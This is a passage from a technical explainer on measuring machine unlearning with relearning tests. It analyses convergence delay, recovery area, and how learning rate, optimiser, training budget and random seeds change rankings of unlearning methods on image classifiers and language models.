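But a high starting loss inflates this score even more than it inflates relearn time, since doubling L₀ doubles the delay. Scoring the share of wrong answers limits this effect, since each step can then add at most 1.

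### Where the theoretical bound comes from

Tran and Woo also derive an upper limit on the delay for a simple loss shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The limit depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The loss is assumed to be μ-strongly convex and β-smooth, which means that its curvature in every direction is at least μ and at most β, where μ is greater than zero.

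Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Let ‖∇L(t)‖ be the steepness of the loss after t steps, and use a learning rate of 1/β. Since the curvature never exceeds β, each step lowers the loss by at least a certain amount:

L(t + 1) ≤ L(t) − ‖∇L(t)‖² / (2β).

Since the curvature is never below μ, the bowl can be nearly flat only close to its lowest point, where the loss is L*:

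‖∇L(t)‖² ≥ 2μ · [L(t) − L*].

Write e(t) for the excess loss L(t) − L*. Putting the second inequality into the first gives

e(t + 1) ≤ (1 − μ/β) · e(t).

Each step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/β of the remaining excess loss, and after t steps at most (1 − μ/β)^t · e(0) is left. Adding up all the steps gives a geometric series. The sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1 / (1 − q), and with q = 1 − μ/β this is β/μ. So

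e(0) + e(1) + e(2) + … ≤ (β/μ) · e(0).

If β = 10, μ = 0.1 and the model starts with an excess loss of 2, the total can't exceed 200. Tran and Woo derive the same limit with an integral and a learning rate that adapts to the curvature at each step. They interpret the condition number, β/μ, as the difficulty of relearning, and e(0) as how badly the model performs when relearning begins.

### Why the bound says little about deep networks

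The loss of a deep network has no single lowest point. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Doubling all the weights into such a unit, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's answers. So if any set of weights has the lowest loss, infinitely many do, and the smallest curvature at each of them is zero. The lemma that Tran and Woo use to describe the curvature allows μ = 0, but β/μ then has no finite value, so the limit no longer applies.

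The limit is nearly useless when μ is positive but small. With β = 10 and an excess loss of 2, reducing μ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the limit from 200 to 200,000.

The theory also assumes that training leads to the optimal weights from any starting point. In a deep network, one run may level off slightly above another. If a run stays 0.01 above E*, every further step adds 0.01 to the delay, so the score is finite only because the run stops.

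Stopping early matters for another reason. In the convex case, the part of the delay that a tester misses after K steps is at most

(β/μ) · e(0) · exp(−μK/β).

Tran and Woo summarise this as an error that shrinks like exp(−K), but the speed depends on the condition number, β/μ. If β/μ is 10, a run of 100 steps is long enough, because the possible error by then is less than 0.005% of the limit for the full delay. If β/μ is 1,000, the possible error is still 90% of that limit, so the run is far too short.

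A more basic problem is that the result is an upper limit. Showing that relearning must be slow would require a lower limit, and the only one Tran and Woo prove is zero. An unlearning method can raise the upper limit, by raising the condition number and the starting loss, without making relearning slower. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether relearning is slow.

### Convergence delay in practice

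In experiments on image classifiers, Tran and Woo trained each unlearned model on the forget set for 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch. Their score is the sum of the error rates measured after every epoch. The theory for convex losses does not apply to this version of the score, because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful slope. The score is still easy to interpret, since a model that never recovered would score about 100, and dividing any score by 100 gives roughly the average error over the run.

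One comparison gave the following scores.

| Model | Convergence delay | Share of the reference's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained reference | 44.91 | 100% |
| Random labels | 30.82 | 69% |
| SCRUB | 8.37 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning | 4.32 | 10% |

On average during relearning, the retrained reference got about 45% of the forget set wrong, while the fine-tuned model got 4% wrong. A gap that large is good evidence that fine-tuning left much of the information in place, at least under these settings. The scores depend on the step size and optimiser, so the reference's score of 44.91 is not a target for other experiments.

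Tran and Woo treat a higher delay as better and designed an unlearning method to increase it. Without a reference to compare against, this can favour models that unlearning has damaged. For example, they tested SALUN, which mainly changes the weights that matter most for the forget set. They report that it had a relatively high delay after forgetting a random 30% of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. But its accuracy on the retained images was only 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained reference.

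*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, some of which recovered little in a relearning test because their general behaviour had already collapsed. A high delay is good evidence of forgetting only if the model still works. A delay far above the reference's is a warning sign, as is an Anamnesis Index far above 1.

### Recovery area

In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) rescale the relearning curve before averaging it so that they can compare language models that start from different levels after unlearning. They used the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 and TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors.

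They trained each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 examples in the forget set for 64 steps, with four examples per batch. After 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, they measured the average probability p that the model gave to the correct answers on all 400. Each measurement then becomes a share of the distance back to the original model:

y = (p − p₀) / (p_original − p₀),

where p₀ is the probability before relearning. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If the original model gives the answers a probability of 0.9 and the unlearned model starts at 0.1, a rise to 0.5 is a recovery of 0.5.

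Numbering the eight measurements from 0 to 7, the recovery area is the average height of the curve over the seven intervals between them:

A = (1/7) · [(y₀ + y₁)/2 + (y₁ + y₂)/2 + … + (y₆ + y₇)/2].

A lower area means slower recovery. Because y₀ is always 0, even a model that recovered completely after one step would score 0.93.

The formula weights every interval equally, although their lengths differ greatly. The first four intervals cover only 8 of the 64 training steps but make up 57% of the score, while the last covers 32 steps and makes up 14%. This weighting can change which model looks better, as two invented curves show.

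| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

C recovers a little immediately and then stops, while D starts slowly and recovers completely. Tang and Khanna's formula gives an area of 0.35 for C and 0.24 for D, so D seems more resistant. Weighting each interval by its number of steps gives 0.39 for C and 0.62 for D, which reverses the ranking.

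Giving more weight to early steps is reasonable if the main worry is that a few updates could bring the data back. But evaluating at different points gives a different score for the same curve, so recovery areas are comparable only between tests that evaluate at the same points.

### What Tang and Khanna found

Tang and Khanna used the score to test an addition to existing unlearning methods. The addition pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set. They added it to SimNPO, which trains a language model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability, and repeated the comparison with three seeds. All the runs started from the same published model, so the seeds varied the unlearning but not the original training.

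| Recovery area | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 0.310 | 0.352 | 0.324 | 0.329 |
| SimNPO with the addition | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
| Change | −0.069 | −0.134 | −0.100 | −0.101 |

The area fell with every seed, by an average of 0.101 with a standard deviation of 0.032. This is fairly good evidence that the addition slows relearning in this setting. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval from three differences runs from about 0.02 to 0.18.

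The same addition reduced the area from 0.383 to 0.130 for GradDiff, a method that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. For NPO, a close relative of SimNPO, the area was only 0.068 without the addition and 0.077 with it. Tang and Khanna report just one value for each case, so the small increase for NPO may be due to chance.

A low area can overstate how much a model has forgotten, because rescaling subtracts whatever the model can still recall before relearning. A model that has forgotten little and then barely changes during relearning therefore gets an excellent score. NPO's low area would rank it as the most successful method, but in the paper's main comparison on the same language model, it left the answers it was meant to forget with an average probability of 0.36, compared with 0.12 after SimNPO. If unlearning hardly lowers the probability, the denominator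 is close to zero and small errors can produce almost any value.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handles unequal starting points without rescaling. It saves a copy of the model after every epoch of unlearning, runs the relearning test on each copy, and compares methods at copies with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set. This takes many more relearning runs. A tester with less compute can at least report p₀ next to the area.

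Tang and Khanna also checked whether their addition slowed relearning by damaging the model. They varied the addition's strength, measured the recovery area with one seed, and used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that the model's answers to forget-set questions were coherent text.

| Strength of the addition | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence of answers | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.781 | 0.585 | 0.481 |
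| Recovery area | 0.310 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

At a strength of 1.0, which the three-seed comparison used, many answers became repetitive or garbled. A strength of 0.3 gave the lowest area and kept the answers as coherent as those of plain SimNPO, so garbled output doesn't explain the slower recovery. The four strengths above zero differ too little to rank from a single seed.

The recovery area also doesn't compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Its scale runs from the unlearned model's starting point to the original model, so an area of 0.228 could be higher or lower than the retrained model's. Tang and Khanna used a retrained model for TOFU in their other measurements. Training it on the same 40 examples for 64 steps would give its recovery area for comparison.

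## How the optimiser, learning rate and budget change the result

Two testers who relearn the same model on the same data can get very different relearn times if they choose different training settings. A loss with a single weight, L = ½w², shows the effect of the learning rate. Its curvature is 1 and its lowest point is at w = 0. The slope at w is w itself, so a step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes the weight to

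(1 − η) · w.

At a learning rate of η, shrinking the distance to the minimum tenfold takes ln(0.1) / ln(1 − η) steps, which is about 230 steps at a rate of 0.01 and 22 at 0.1. If an epoch has 400 steps and the tester evaluates only at the end of each epoch, both runs get a relearn time of one epoch despite this tenfold difference. Above a learning rate of 2, every step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it started, so training diverges.

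The learning rate can also reverse a comparison between two models. If the curvature is c, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηc. Suppose model A has a curvature of 1 and model B has a curvature of 10. They need the following numbers of steps to shrink the distance tenfold.

| Learning rate | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 230 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.19 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 9 | never |

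At a learning rate of 0.01, B relearns about ten times as fast as A. At 0.19, B takes twice as long as A because each step overshoots the minimum, and at 0.25 it diverges. The loss of a real network also curves by different amounts in different directions, so changing the learning rate can also change which of two real networks relearns faster.

### Learning rates on a language model

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) varied the relearning settings for the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. The task was to make the model forget 10% of TOFU's questions about invented authors. They compared RMU and NPO with their own method, FRP, which sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Their score, extraction strength, is the share of the correct answer that the model can complete word for word when given the start. If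 it needs the first 40%, the score is 0.6.

The table gives the scores after one epoch of training on the forget and retain sets together with AdamW, a variant of Adam. A higher score means more recovery.

| Learning rate | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before relearning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
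| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU had the lowest score, which was the best result of all and below even the retrained reference's. Doubling the rate raised RMU's score to 0.461, the worst of all. At the highest rate, RMU and NPO tied, but relearning was damaging every model. The reference's utility, a combined score for its other abilities, fell from 0.593 to 0.446.

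Chen and colleagues used a single seed throughout, so the gap between 0.120 for FRP and 0.137 for NPO could be due to chance. RMU's jump is much larger, and chance is unlikely to explain it because RMU also scores high at the next two learning rates.

### Why a learning rate does not carry over between optimisers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam also divides by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so the weight moves by roughly the learning rate however small the gradient is. If the gradient is steady at 0.001 and the learning rate is 10⁻⁴, SGD moves the weight by 10⁻⁷ and Adam by about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times as far.

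Chen and colleagues tried five optimisers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, again for one epoch on both sets.

| Optimiser | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | FRP | Reference's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before relearning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.593 |
| SGD | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.592 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.592 |
| Adafactor | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.297 |
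| AdamW | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.446 |
| Adagrad | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 | 0.583 |

SGD recovered almost nothing from any model, and adding momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, made little difference. Adafactor halved the reference model's utility and damaged the other models too. Chen and colleagues conclude that these three settings do not work as tests, and that the choice of optimiser matters more than the learning rate.

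Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. They ran every optimiser at the same learning rate, at which SGD takes tiny steps and AdamW takes large ones, so SGD might have recovered the data with a higher learning rate. Changing only AdamW's learning rate moved RMU's score between 0.047 and 0.611, about as much as changing the optimiser did.

### Settings in which no model recovers

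The RMU model did not recover at all with SGD but reached 0.597 with Adagrad, so its failure to recover with SGD did not show that it had forgotten. When training is too weak to bring knowledge back, a model fails to recover whether it has lost the knowledge or only hidden it, so the failure is not evidence for either.

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), hardly any of the models changed during relearning at a tenth of the learning rate used in the main experiments. A paper that reported only the lower rate could have presented every method as resistant to relearning.

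Chen and colleagues keep only the settings in which at least one unlearned model's score rises by 0.10 or more. Eight settings pass, and FRP has the lowest score of the three unlearned models in all eight. AdamW at 10⁻⁴ narrowly fails because the largest rise is 0.099, for RMU. Of the five optimisers at that learning rate, only Adagrad passes.

This rule would fail if every unlearning method had worked, because no model would recover in any setting and the tester could not tell successful forgetting from a weak test. Testing the original model would not help, because it has no lost knowledge to recover.

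An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suggests a better check. They trained small language models on English and Korean, aiming to remove the Korean, and others on arithmetic, aiming to remove multiplication and division. They then trained each original model to imitate a model that had never learned the unwanted skill, until the two gave almost the same outputs. When both were trained on the forget data for 500 steps, the imitator recovered the skill much faster than the model that had never learned it, at every learning rate they tried.

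A tester could make such an imitator on purpose and include it in the test. The tester could then rule out settings too weak for the imitator to recover, and settings so harsh that they ruin the retrained reference's general performance.

### How long the models train

A longer relearning budget makes recovery more likely for every model, including the reference. Chen and colleagues measured this with AdamW at 10⁻⁵.

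| Epochs | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. FRP was 0.052 above the reference after one epoch and 0.387 above it after ten. With a recovery threshold of 0.3, and counting only the epochs in the table, RMU would have a relearn time of one epoch, NPO and FRP of five, and the reference of ten.

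Lee and colleagues also compared budgets of 40 and 500 steps. Several methods designed to resist relearning did noticeably worse after 500.

The choice of relearning data can change the number of steps as well. The scores below are for one epoch with AdamW at 10⁻⁵.

| Relearning data | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retain set | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
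| Forget set | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Forget set, paraphrased | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| Forget and retain examples in equal parts | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| Both sets in full | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |

The RMU model barely recovered when trained on either the forget set or the retained examples alone, but recovered strongly when trained on both. The combined set has 4,000 examples and the forget set has 400, so at the same batch size the combined run takes ten times as many steps as the run on the forget set alone. Either the retained examples or the extra steps may have helped the model recover. Training on the forget set alone for ten epochs would match the number of steps in the combined run and help separate these explanations.

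### Batch size and schedule

In the one-weight example, 230 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 have the same effect as 22 steps at 0.1. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives 2.3 and 2.2, so for small rates this product is a rough measure of how much training a model has had. *RULER* (2026) uses the same idea when comparing three learning rates for unlearning, and scales the number of epochs to keep the total size of the updates similar. The product is less useful for comparing optimisers, because their steps differ in size even at the same rate.

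Raising the batch size from 100 to 500 cuts the number of steps per epoch to a fifth. If the learning rate stays the same, the product of learning rate and steps also falls to a fifth per epoch, so relearning will usually take more epochs. Larger batches also make each gradient less noisy, so runs with different batch sizes will not be identical even if the product is the same.

A schedule changes the learning rate during the run. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the rate rises over the first 3% of the steps and then falls linearly. If the rate starts and ends at zero, its average is half the peak, so reporting only the peak overstates the amount of training.

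A falling rate also makes the relearn time depend on the budget. If the rate falls linearly from η to zero over the run, the rates in the first 100 steps add up to about 50η with a budget of 100 steps, but about 75η with a budget of 200. A model could cross the threshold at step 90 of the longer run and never cross it in the shorter one. A constant rate avoids this problem and lets a tester extend a censored run without changing the part already completed.

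### Convergence delay at different learning rates

Tran and Woo checked whether their score, the sum of the errors over 100 epochs of relearning, depends on the learning rate. They ran the relearning on image classifiers with SGD at rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. When the forget set was a random selection of images, lower rates slightly raised the scores and slightly changed the ranking. When it consisted of whole classes, the ranking also mostly held, but the scores moved closer together as the rate fell and were almost indistinguishable at 10⁻⁶.

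We would expect this bunching with a fixed number of epochs. At a very low learning rate the models hardly change, so each one's score is close to 100 times its starting error. If every model starts by getting nearly all the forgotten images wrong, every score is close to 100.

For the same reason, the stable ranking for random forget sets is less reassuring. After unlearning a random 30% of Tiny ImageNet, the models started relearning with different accuracies on the forget set. The middle column gives these accuracies, and the last column gives the score each model would get if it learned nothing in 100 epochs.

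| Model | Accuracy before relearning | Score without any relearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained reference | 47.0% | 53.0 |
| SALUN | 50.7% | 49.3 |
| Random labels | 51.2% | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 39.1 |
| SCRUB | 64.2% | 35.8 |

Tran and Woo report that the retrained reference scored highest in nearly all their tests with random forget sets, and that fine-tuning and SCRUB scored lowest at every learning rate. The models' starting accuracies alone would produce this ranking. At very low learning rates, a stable ranking may therefore reflect those accuracies and show little about how fast each model relearns.

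### The reversal in image generation

Tran and Woo's unlearning method has two components meant to slow relearning. One raises the loss on the forget set, and the other shrinks the weights and adds noise to them. In their experiments with image classifiers, the versions with noise generally had high convergence delays. They then added the components to two existing methods for making the image generator Stable Diffusion forget how to produce nude images, and used Adam for relearning.

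| Convergence delay | ESD | SALUN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing method alone | 538.0 | 530.4 |
| With raised loss | 526.7 | 523.8 |
| With noise | 524.1 | 525.4 |
| With both | 517.2 | 506.5 |

The models with the added components relearned faster in every case. Tran and Woo intended the opposite, and suggest that Adam's behaviour is responsible. This is plausible, because their method is designed to make the loss much more sharply curved in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent in particular. If one weight has a curvature of 100 and another a curvature of 1, gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.02 to avoid diverging. The second weight then needs at least 114 steps to move nine-tenths of the way to its minimum. Adam scales the steps for each weight separately, which can remove much of this slowdown.

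But the type of network, the task and the score also changed between the classifiers and Stable Diffusion. The classifiers' score added up wrong answers, while Stable Diffusion's measured how far its predictions were from the original model's. Any of these changes could have caused the reversal. Relearning the same classifiers with Adam would have isolated the effect of the optimiser.

The differences are only about 4 to 5% when both components are present, and Tran and Woo describe the relearning scores as comparable. Their table doesn't include variation between seeds or a retrained reference, so it doesn't show which model was closest to real forgetting.

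### Choosing the settings for a comparison

The simplest policy is to use one fixed setting for every model. Tang and Khanna did this so that the runs would differ only in the model they started from. TRIAGE does the same and claims only to rank the models at that budget, which is all a fixed setting can support. However, a fixed setting may suit some models better than others. In Chen and colleagues' test, for example, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ made RMU look best.

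Tuning the settings separately for each model gives a better estimate of how much it can recover. *TamperBench* (2026) automates this tuning and limits how much general ability the model may lose. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) chooses the number of steps and the learning rate that give the strongest recovery, ignoring the model's other abilities. This is reasonable for testing whether the information survives at all, since a model that has become useless for other tasks may still produce an answer it was meant to forget.

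A search must be equally thorough for every model, because the best of many noisy results is usually higher than the true value. If results vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 5 trials is on average 1.2 points too high, and the best of 50 is 2.2 points too high. A model that gets more trials will therefore tend to look as if it has forgotten less.

Researchers can avoid this inequality by testing every model on the same grid of settings and reporting the strongest recovery. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Erase or Hide?* for questions about celebrities, retraining each language model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and scoring it on the rest. They tried three learning rates, took the highest accuracy at any point during relearning, and averaged it over three runs.

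Yang and colleagues chose the range of their grid after trying different learning rates on models unlearned with gradient ascent and a closely related method. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, found that the best rate depends on the unlearning method. They counted how many updates image classifiers needed to learn an unlearned class and a class they had never seen. A rate of 0.001 best separated the two classes for most methods, but not for gradient ascent or a method based on it, and at 0.1 the test stopped working. A range chosen with gradient ascent might therefore miss the best rate for another method. If a model recovers most at the edge of the grid, the tester should extend the grid for every model.

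Xiao and colleagues dealt with the problem by averaging relearn times over several learning rates, which worked better than any single rate without tuning for each method. An average is less sensitive than a maximum to one lucky run, but including settings that are too weak or too harsh can hide a strong recovery. Lee and colleagues took the strongest recovery over several learning rates at each number of steps, and then the average.

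Applying these policies to Chen and colleagues' learning-rate results gives the following scores.

| Policy | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Fixed rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Average over five rates | 0.095 | 0.322 | 0.181 | 0.146 |
| Strongest of five rates | 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.270 | 0.207 |

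RMU ranks first only at the lowest fixed rate. The other three policies all give the same order. The reference's strongest recovery is twice its score at the lowest rate, so the reference has to be tested on the same grid as the unlearned models. A grid of five rates takes five times as much computation as a single setting, but shows whether the ranking depends on the rate. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) used up to 26 test settings, varying the learning rate, schedule, optimiser and batch size.

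### Unequal tuning of the unlearning methods

Even a fair relearning test gives a misleading comparison if the researchers tuned one unlearning method more carefully than another. According to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), unlearning methods are much more sensitive to their settings than ordinary training is. In one case, running one fewer unlearning step let an attacker identify 24.5% of the forgotten examples while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also found that the learning rate used for unlearning strongly affected several measures of forgetting.

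Two RMU models in Chen and colleagues' results show how large such effects may be. Both were trained to forget the same 10% of TOFU, and they had nearly the same utility, 0.577 and 0.581. After one epoch of training on the forget set, one reached an extraction strength of 0.420 and the other 0.038. They were different checkpoints of the same method, so neither result represents RMU in general.

Researchers often tune their own method and take the settings for its competitors from earlier papers. Yang and colleagues tried four strengths of their method and considered accuracy after relearning when choosing one. They took most settings for the other methods from earlier work, but ran small searches for NPO and RMU. Their method therefore had the advantage of being tuned on the same kind of test later used to rank it.

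Its lead was sometimes small. On Llama 3.2, after relearning on 10% of the forget set, it recovered 14.8% of the remaining answers and NPO recovered 18.3%. The forget set had only about 33 questions, so each answer was worth at least 3 percentage points and the difference was about one answer.

For the unlearning step, Tran and Woo ran SALUN with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, but ran random labelling, a similar method, with Adam at 0.0001. After unlearning 30% of Tiny ImageNet, the SALUN model was 19 percentage points less accurate on the retained images than the random-labelling model. Either the method or its settings could have caused the extra damage, which may have slowed SALUN's relearning.

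*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares two methods more fairly by giving them the same optimiser, batch size, limit of 120 steps and stopping rule. It runs them at three learning rates with five seeds each, and reports how much the results vary across the settings. The shared settings may still suit one method better, and one method may damage the model more than the other.

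Researchers can also vary the strength of each method and compare models that are equally useful after unlearning. In Chen and colleagues' direct comparison on 10% of TOFU, relearning on both sets raised extraction strength by 0.644 for RMU and 0.059 for FRP, an elevenfold difference. But FRP's utility was 0.408, compared with 0.577 for RMU. When they compared versions with a utility of about 0.52, the increases were 0.304 for RMU and 0.156 for FRP, a twofold difference.

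## How random seeds change the result

Even with every setting fixed in advance, relearn time can differ between repeats because chance affects both the models and the relearning. A five-step difference between two unlearning methods means little if a new seed can change either result by ten steps.

### Where chance comes in

Original models trained with different seeds may compute different features and memorise different examples, so the same unlearning method starts from a different network each time. The unlearning seed adds more variation, for instance by changing the random labels or noise the method uses.

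The relearning seed matters most when recovery is very fast, because the model has seen only a few batches by the time it crosses the threshold. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited different parts of a model that had memorised a secret text, then trained the model on the secret again. The secret came back in one to three steps after the edits, compared with two steps for the unedited model. With only one relearning time per edit, a shift of a single step would change the ranking, but it would still be true that none of the edits made the secret hard to relearn.

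The choice of forget set also affects relearn time. *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (2024) compared random examples with easy targets for a membership-inference attack, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a given example. After several unlearning methods, the easy targets took longer to relearn, which the paper attributes to the models having retained less about them. But these examples were also unusual, with model outputs in the lowest fifth, and they may be hard for any network to learn, including one that never saw them. Measuring how long a retrained reference model takes to learn them would help separate the two explanations.

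The retrained reference varies with its own seed as well.

Any of these can change when the relearning curve crosses the threshold, because they can change where the curve starts or how fast it falls. In the earlier exponential example, the relearn time is ln(L₀ / τ) / k, where L₀ is the starting loss, τ is the threshold and k is the speed of relearning. The table shows the effect of changing either L₀ or k by 10%, starting from L₀ = 2 and k = 0.5.

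| Change | Epochs to reach a loss of 1.0 | Epochs to reach a loss of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.39 | 5.99 |
| Starting loss 10% higher | 1.58 | 6.18 |
| Speed 10% lower | 1.54 | 6.66 |

A higher starting loss adds 0.19 epochs at either threshold. Slower relearning adds 0.15 epochs at the high threshold and 0.67 at the low one. Seeds that mainly affect the speed of relearning will therefore cause more variation in relearn time when the threshold is low.

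### Splitting the variation

To find out how much of the variation comes from the training seed, let Z be the relearn time, S the training seed and μ the average of Z over all seeds. Write m(S) for the average relearn time of models that share training seed S, over all unlearning and relearning seeds. Any single result differs from μ by

Z − μ = [m(S) − μ] + [Z − m(S)].

The first bracket is the effect of the training seed, and the second is everything that varies once the original model is fixed. Variance is the average squared difference from μ, so we square both sides and take the average. This gives the average square of each bracket, plus twice the average of their product. For any given training seed, the first bracket is a constant and the second averages to zero, so the product also averages to zero. What remains is

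var(Z) = var(E[Z | S]) + E[var(Z | S)],

where E[Z | S] is another way to write m(S). The first term is the variance between training seeds, and the second is the average variance within one.

Suppose a tester trains three original models and runs unlearning and relearning three times on each. The variance of the average relearn time is then the variance from training divided by three, the number of training runs, plus the variance from unlearning and relearning divided by nine, the total number of those runs.

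| Training seed | Relearn times, in steps | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 20, 22, 24 | 22 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 30, 32, 34 | 32 | 2.67 |

The mean relearn times for the training seeds, 12, 22 and 32 steps, have a variance of 66.67, and the average variance within a training seed is 2.67. The training seed therefore accounts for 96% of the total variance of 69.33. The standard deviation is 8.3 steps across all nine runs but 1.6 steps for the first training seed alone. A tester who used only that seed would report a relearn time of about 12 steps with little variation, while another training seed could have given about 32.

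Repeating the unlearning on the same original model cannot fix this. With I training seeds and J runs for each, the variance of the overall average is

(1 / I) · (σ²_train + σ²_runs / J),

where σ²_train is the variance between training seeds and σ²_runs the variance within them. More runs per model shrink only the second term. If the variances in the example were exact, the average would have these standard deviations:

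| Training seeds | Runs for each | Standard deviation of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.8 |

The standard error for the three-by-three design is 4.7. Treating the nine runs as independent would give 8.3 / √9 = 2.8, which is too low. The 4.7 is itself a rough estimate, because three training seeds are too few to estimate σ²_train well.

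### Measurements with 75 training seeds

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues measured both parts of the variance for image classifiers in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*. They criticise the common practice of training one model and running unlearning on it three to ten times, or only once if the method has no randomness of its own.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with 75 training seeds, and each unlearning method was run ten times on every network. One task was to forget a whole class of CIFAR-100, or of CIFAR-20, which groups the same 100 classes into 20 broader ones. The other was to forget one of the original classes within a CIFAR-20 group. The experiments repeated each task for five classes and measured accuracy on test images of the forgotten class.

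SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set, and LFSSD is a variant of it. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget set. UNSIR uses artificial noise images to damage the network's performance on the forgotten class, then repairs its performance on the other classes. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points, calculated as the square roots of the average variances that Lanyon and colleagues report.

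| Method | Whole class: training seed | Whole class: unlearning seed | Subclass: training seed | Subclass: unlearning seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | 21.3 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| LFSSD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

SSD always gives the same result on the same original model, but its accuracy on the forgotten class varied by about 21 points when the original model was trained with different seeds. LFSSD's results did not vary when it had to forget a whole class, but they did when it had to forget a subclass. These results are averages over quite different cases, and SSD's variance differed so much between classes that 21 points is not typical of any one class.

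The unlearning seed sometimes mattered more than the training seed. It caused much more variation for random labels on subclasses, and somewhat more for Bad Teacher. A tester who doesn't know in advance which seed matters more for their method needs to vary both.

### A deterministic method that was not deterministic

The SSD and LFSSD rows come from corrected code. Both methods estimate how important a weight is by averaging its squared gradients over the examples. The original code instead averaged the gradients within each batch and then squared that average. Suppose four examples give a weight the gradients 1, 1, −1 and −1. The average of the squares is 1. If the batches are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the original code also gets 1, but if they are (1, −1) and (1, −1), it gets 0. The estimate was therefore biased and depended on the order of the data.

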